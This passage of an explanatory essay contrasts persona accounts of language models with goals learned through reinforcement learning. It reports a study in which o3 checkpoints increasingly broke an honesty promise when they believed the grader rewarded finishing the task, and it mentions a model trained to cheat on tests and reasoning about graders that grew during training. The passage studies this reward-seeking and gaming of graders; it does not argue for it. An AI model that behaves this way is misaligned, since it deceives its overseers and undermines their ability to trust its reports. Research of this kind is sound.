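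The most important difference is the range of tasks each demonstrator performs. Each DQN agent played one game, and most robot operators' habits are known from only one kind of task, so a network trained on such data gains little from learning what a demonstrator is like across tasks. In text, writers discuss cooking, politics and their families in the same voice, and characters in novels face many different situations. A language model predicts such text better if it keeps one estimate of the speaker and applies it to every subject. That would explain why traits carry over so readily in language models, while nobody has clearly shown this in game or robot models. If so, the difference comes more from the training data than from the method, and data in which the same robot operators did many tasks could produce something like personas.

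### What long reinforcement learning adds

Selection can only use what the archive contains, but reinforcement learning doesn't need an archive. Networks that start from random weights have learned to play Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. Marks and colleagues accept that enough reinforcement learning could also teach a language model goals that belong to no persona. They had not noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it may become less accurate in the future.

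One candidate for such a goal is reward-seeking, which means doing whatever the model believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores the model's answers during reinforcement learning. A reward-seeker is hard to recognize because it behaves the same as a well-intentioned model whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

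Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task. The documents described what each party wanted but not how any AI behaved, so the models had no behavior to imitate. If a model aims for what its grader rewards, the two copies should act differently.

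The researchers applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
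| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints also followed the grader's preferences more on harmless style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the conflict in the documents was between other parties, such as users and the developer, the models' choices changed much less over the run. In a separate experiment, training an open model to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

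The late checkpoint kept or broke the promise depending on its beliefs about what the grader rewarded. A consistently honest or dishonest character would have acted the same way regardless. The checkpoint's behavior therefore looks more like action reweighting that is always conditioned on a high return than like a persona with stable traits.

A defender of the persona account could reply that human writing is full of students who write what the examiner wants to read and employees who care only about their bonus. Pleasing the grader could be a stable trait of such a character, and reinforcement learning could be giving that character more weight, as it did with Alice. Højmark and colleagues did not test where the behavior came from. One test would be to look for an internal direction for grader-pleasing characters before post-training, then check whether the same direction strengthens during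 reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues cite a related finding by Anthropic that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader lowered its training reward, so the representation was helping it score well, but this result does not show whether training created the representation or only strengthened it.

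Other evidence is mixed. Barzdukas and colleagues cite work by Yang Yue and colleagues in which reinforcement learning seemed mainly to strengthen reasoning the model could already do. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which small language models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles appeared to learn new abilities.

The theory behind the Alice and Bob experiment gives a reason to expect a reward-seeker to spread even if it begins as a minor character. As long as it earns exactly as much reward as a well-intentioned character, the more common of the two gains weight relative to the other, and that may well be the good one. But graders sometimes mistakenly reward behavior their developers did not intend, and the reward-seeker then earns slightly more. In the idealized model, any lasting advantage in average reward, however small, eventually gives it all the weight.
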